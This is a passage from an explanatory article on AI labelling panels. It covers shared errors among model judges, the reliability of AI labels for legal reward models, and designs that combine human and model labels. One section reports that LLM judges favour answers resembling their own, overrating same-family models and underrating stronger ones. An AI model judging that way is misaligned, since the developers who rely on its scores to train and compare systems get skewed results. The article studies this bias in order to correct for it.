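The three-model panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were individually so accurate. But the panel was only about one percentage point more accurate than its average member. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The eleven-judge panel did best on that dataset, with 71.3%.

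Hossain and colleagues also tried two rules that account for the pattern of shared errors when choosing which majority labels to keep. Neither beat a plain majority vote on any of eight fact-checking datasets.

Some of the correlation between leading models' errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and three judges get those pairs right but each independently misjudges another 4% of all pairs. The test would count all three as wrong on the first 4%, so their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.48 even though their real mistakes were independent. The measured correlation was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference labels by reversing up to 10% of them, and the correlation hardly changed, but they used the small open models, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs.

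When 66 programs all gave answers that didn't match an ImageNet picture's label, the label was usually wrong. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a panel of strong models that unanimously contradicts a human label.

### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared errors matter more when a model judges another model's work. If both make the same error, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it mistakes for a wrong one.

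Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Meta model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't fully remove the bias. A chatbot trained on these judges' labels would also learn their biases.

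### Four judges that agreed about the law

High agreement can make AI labels look more trustworthy than they are. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used AI labels to train reward models for legal questions. Four models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, using passages from a legal manual. Half of the sets of passages lacked the passage with the answer, so the right response in those cases was to decline.

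An AI judge labelled all 2,400 answers, and a fixed rule turned its labels into 1,220 comparisons. Three more AI judges then labelled the same answers. Of the comparisons rebuilt from their labels, 91.7% had the same winner, 1.2% had the opposite winner, and the rest presumably became ties.

Most of these comparisons were easy to agree on because in 957 of them one model had answered and the other had declined, so a judge could pick the winner without knowing any law. The additional judges kept the original result in 99.8% of those. The other 263 depended on whether an answer was correct, complete and supported by the passages, and the published totals imply that the additional judges kept the original result in only about 164 of them (62%). The four judges agreed 84% of the time on whether the passages supported an answer, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.38 because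 they called most answers fully supported.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, because all four judges could make the same mistake. This is less likely for correctness, where the judges could compare each answer with one written by an expert. They had no such reference when deciding whether a passage supported a legal claim, so if all four misread the same exception in the manual, they would agree on a wrong label. Franzone and colleagues accept that agreement between models can't replace checks by lawyers, and they recommend that experts review a sample.

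### Whether a person adds more than another model

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and programs make different mistakes. The study used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by three people, and 13 programs trained on other human-labelled pictures. Every program was more accurate than every person. The table shows two possible pairings for one of the weaker programs, which was right 85% of the time. The third column shows how often both members of each pair would have been wrong if their errors had been independent.

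| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 81.9% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| A better program | 90.0% | 1.5% | 7.7% |

The person was right on 72% of the pictures that the program got wrong, while the better program was right on 49% of them. To use all of those corrections, a developer would have to know which label was right each time. But with a simple rule that used the person's label whenever the program was unsure, adding a person still helped more than adding another program. These were image programs trained on the same pictures, so the gap could be smaller for language models that judge chatbot answers.

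Kohli's data also suggest that people are more independent than models, since ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours people, though, because the reference answers came from a human majority. If most of the 100 people shared a misconception, it would count as the correct answer, and a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

### Three ways to combine people and models

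A developer could let a panel of models label everything, have a model flag doubtful human labels for review, or collect labels from people and models who can't see each other's answers. Each design can reveal different shared errors:

| Design | Mistakes most people make | Mistakes most models make | Mistakes common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI panel alone | No human labels to check | Hidden | Hidden |
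| AI flags human labels | Revealed if the model objects and the reviewer agrees | Appear as false alarms, which the reviewer may accept | Hidden |
| Blind labels from both | Revealed as disagreements | Revealed as disagreements | Hidden |

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 factual comparisons, every human labeler is wrong on 50 and every AI model is wrong on 50, with 10 comparisons in both groups. If they make no other mistakes, a panel of AI models will be unanimous on all 1,000 comparisons, so no disagreement will reveal its 50 wrong labels.

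If a model checks the human labels instead, it will flag 80 of them, 40 wrong and 40 right. An expert who settles every case correctly will leave only the 10 mistakes that people and models share. But a reviewer who always trusts the model will leave 50 wrong labels, and so will one who shares every common misconception, including the one about green mucus.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too heavily when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Jain and colleagues also found that combining human and AI ratings, based on how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone.

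Blind labelling would produce the same 80 disagreements in this example, but it prevents the model from going along with the human label and the labellers from copying the model. The expert who settles the disagreements should see both answers without knowing who gave them, as in the GPT-4o study. The labels also have to be independent in practice, which they aren't if labellers paste the question into a chatbot or if the model learned from labels given by people with the same misconception as the labellers.

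When people and models disagree about taste, the developer should keep the human labels. For example, if most people prefer the kinder of two correct answers and the models pick the shorter one, an expert has no mistake to correct.

None of the three designs would reveal the 10 mistakes that people and models share. An expert could look for them in a random sample of the 920 comparisons on which everyone agreed, but a sample of 100 would contain none of them about a third of the time. With a sample of 300, that chance falls to 2%.
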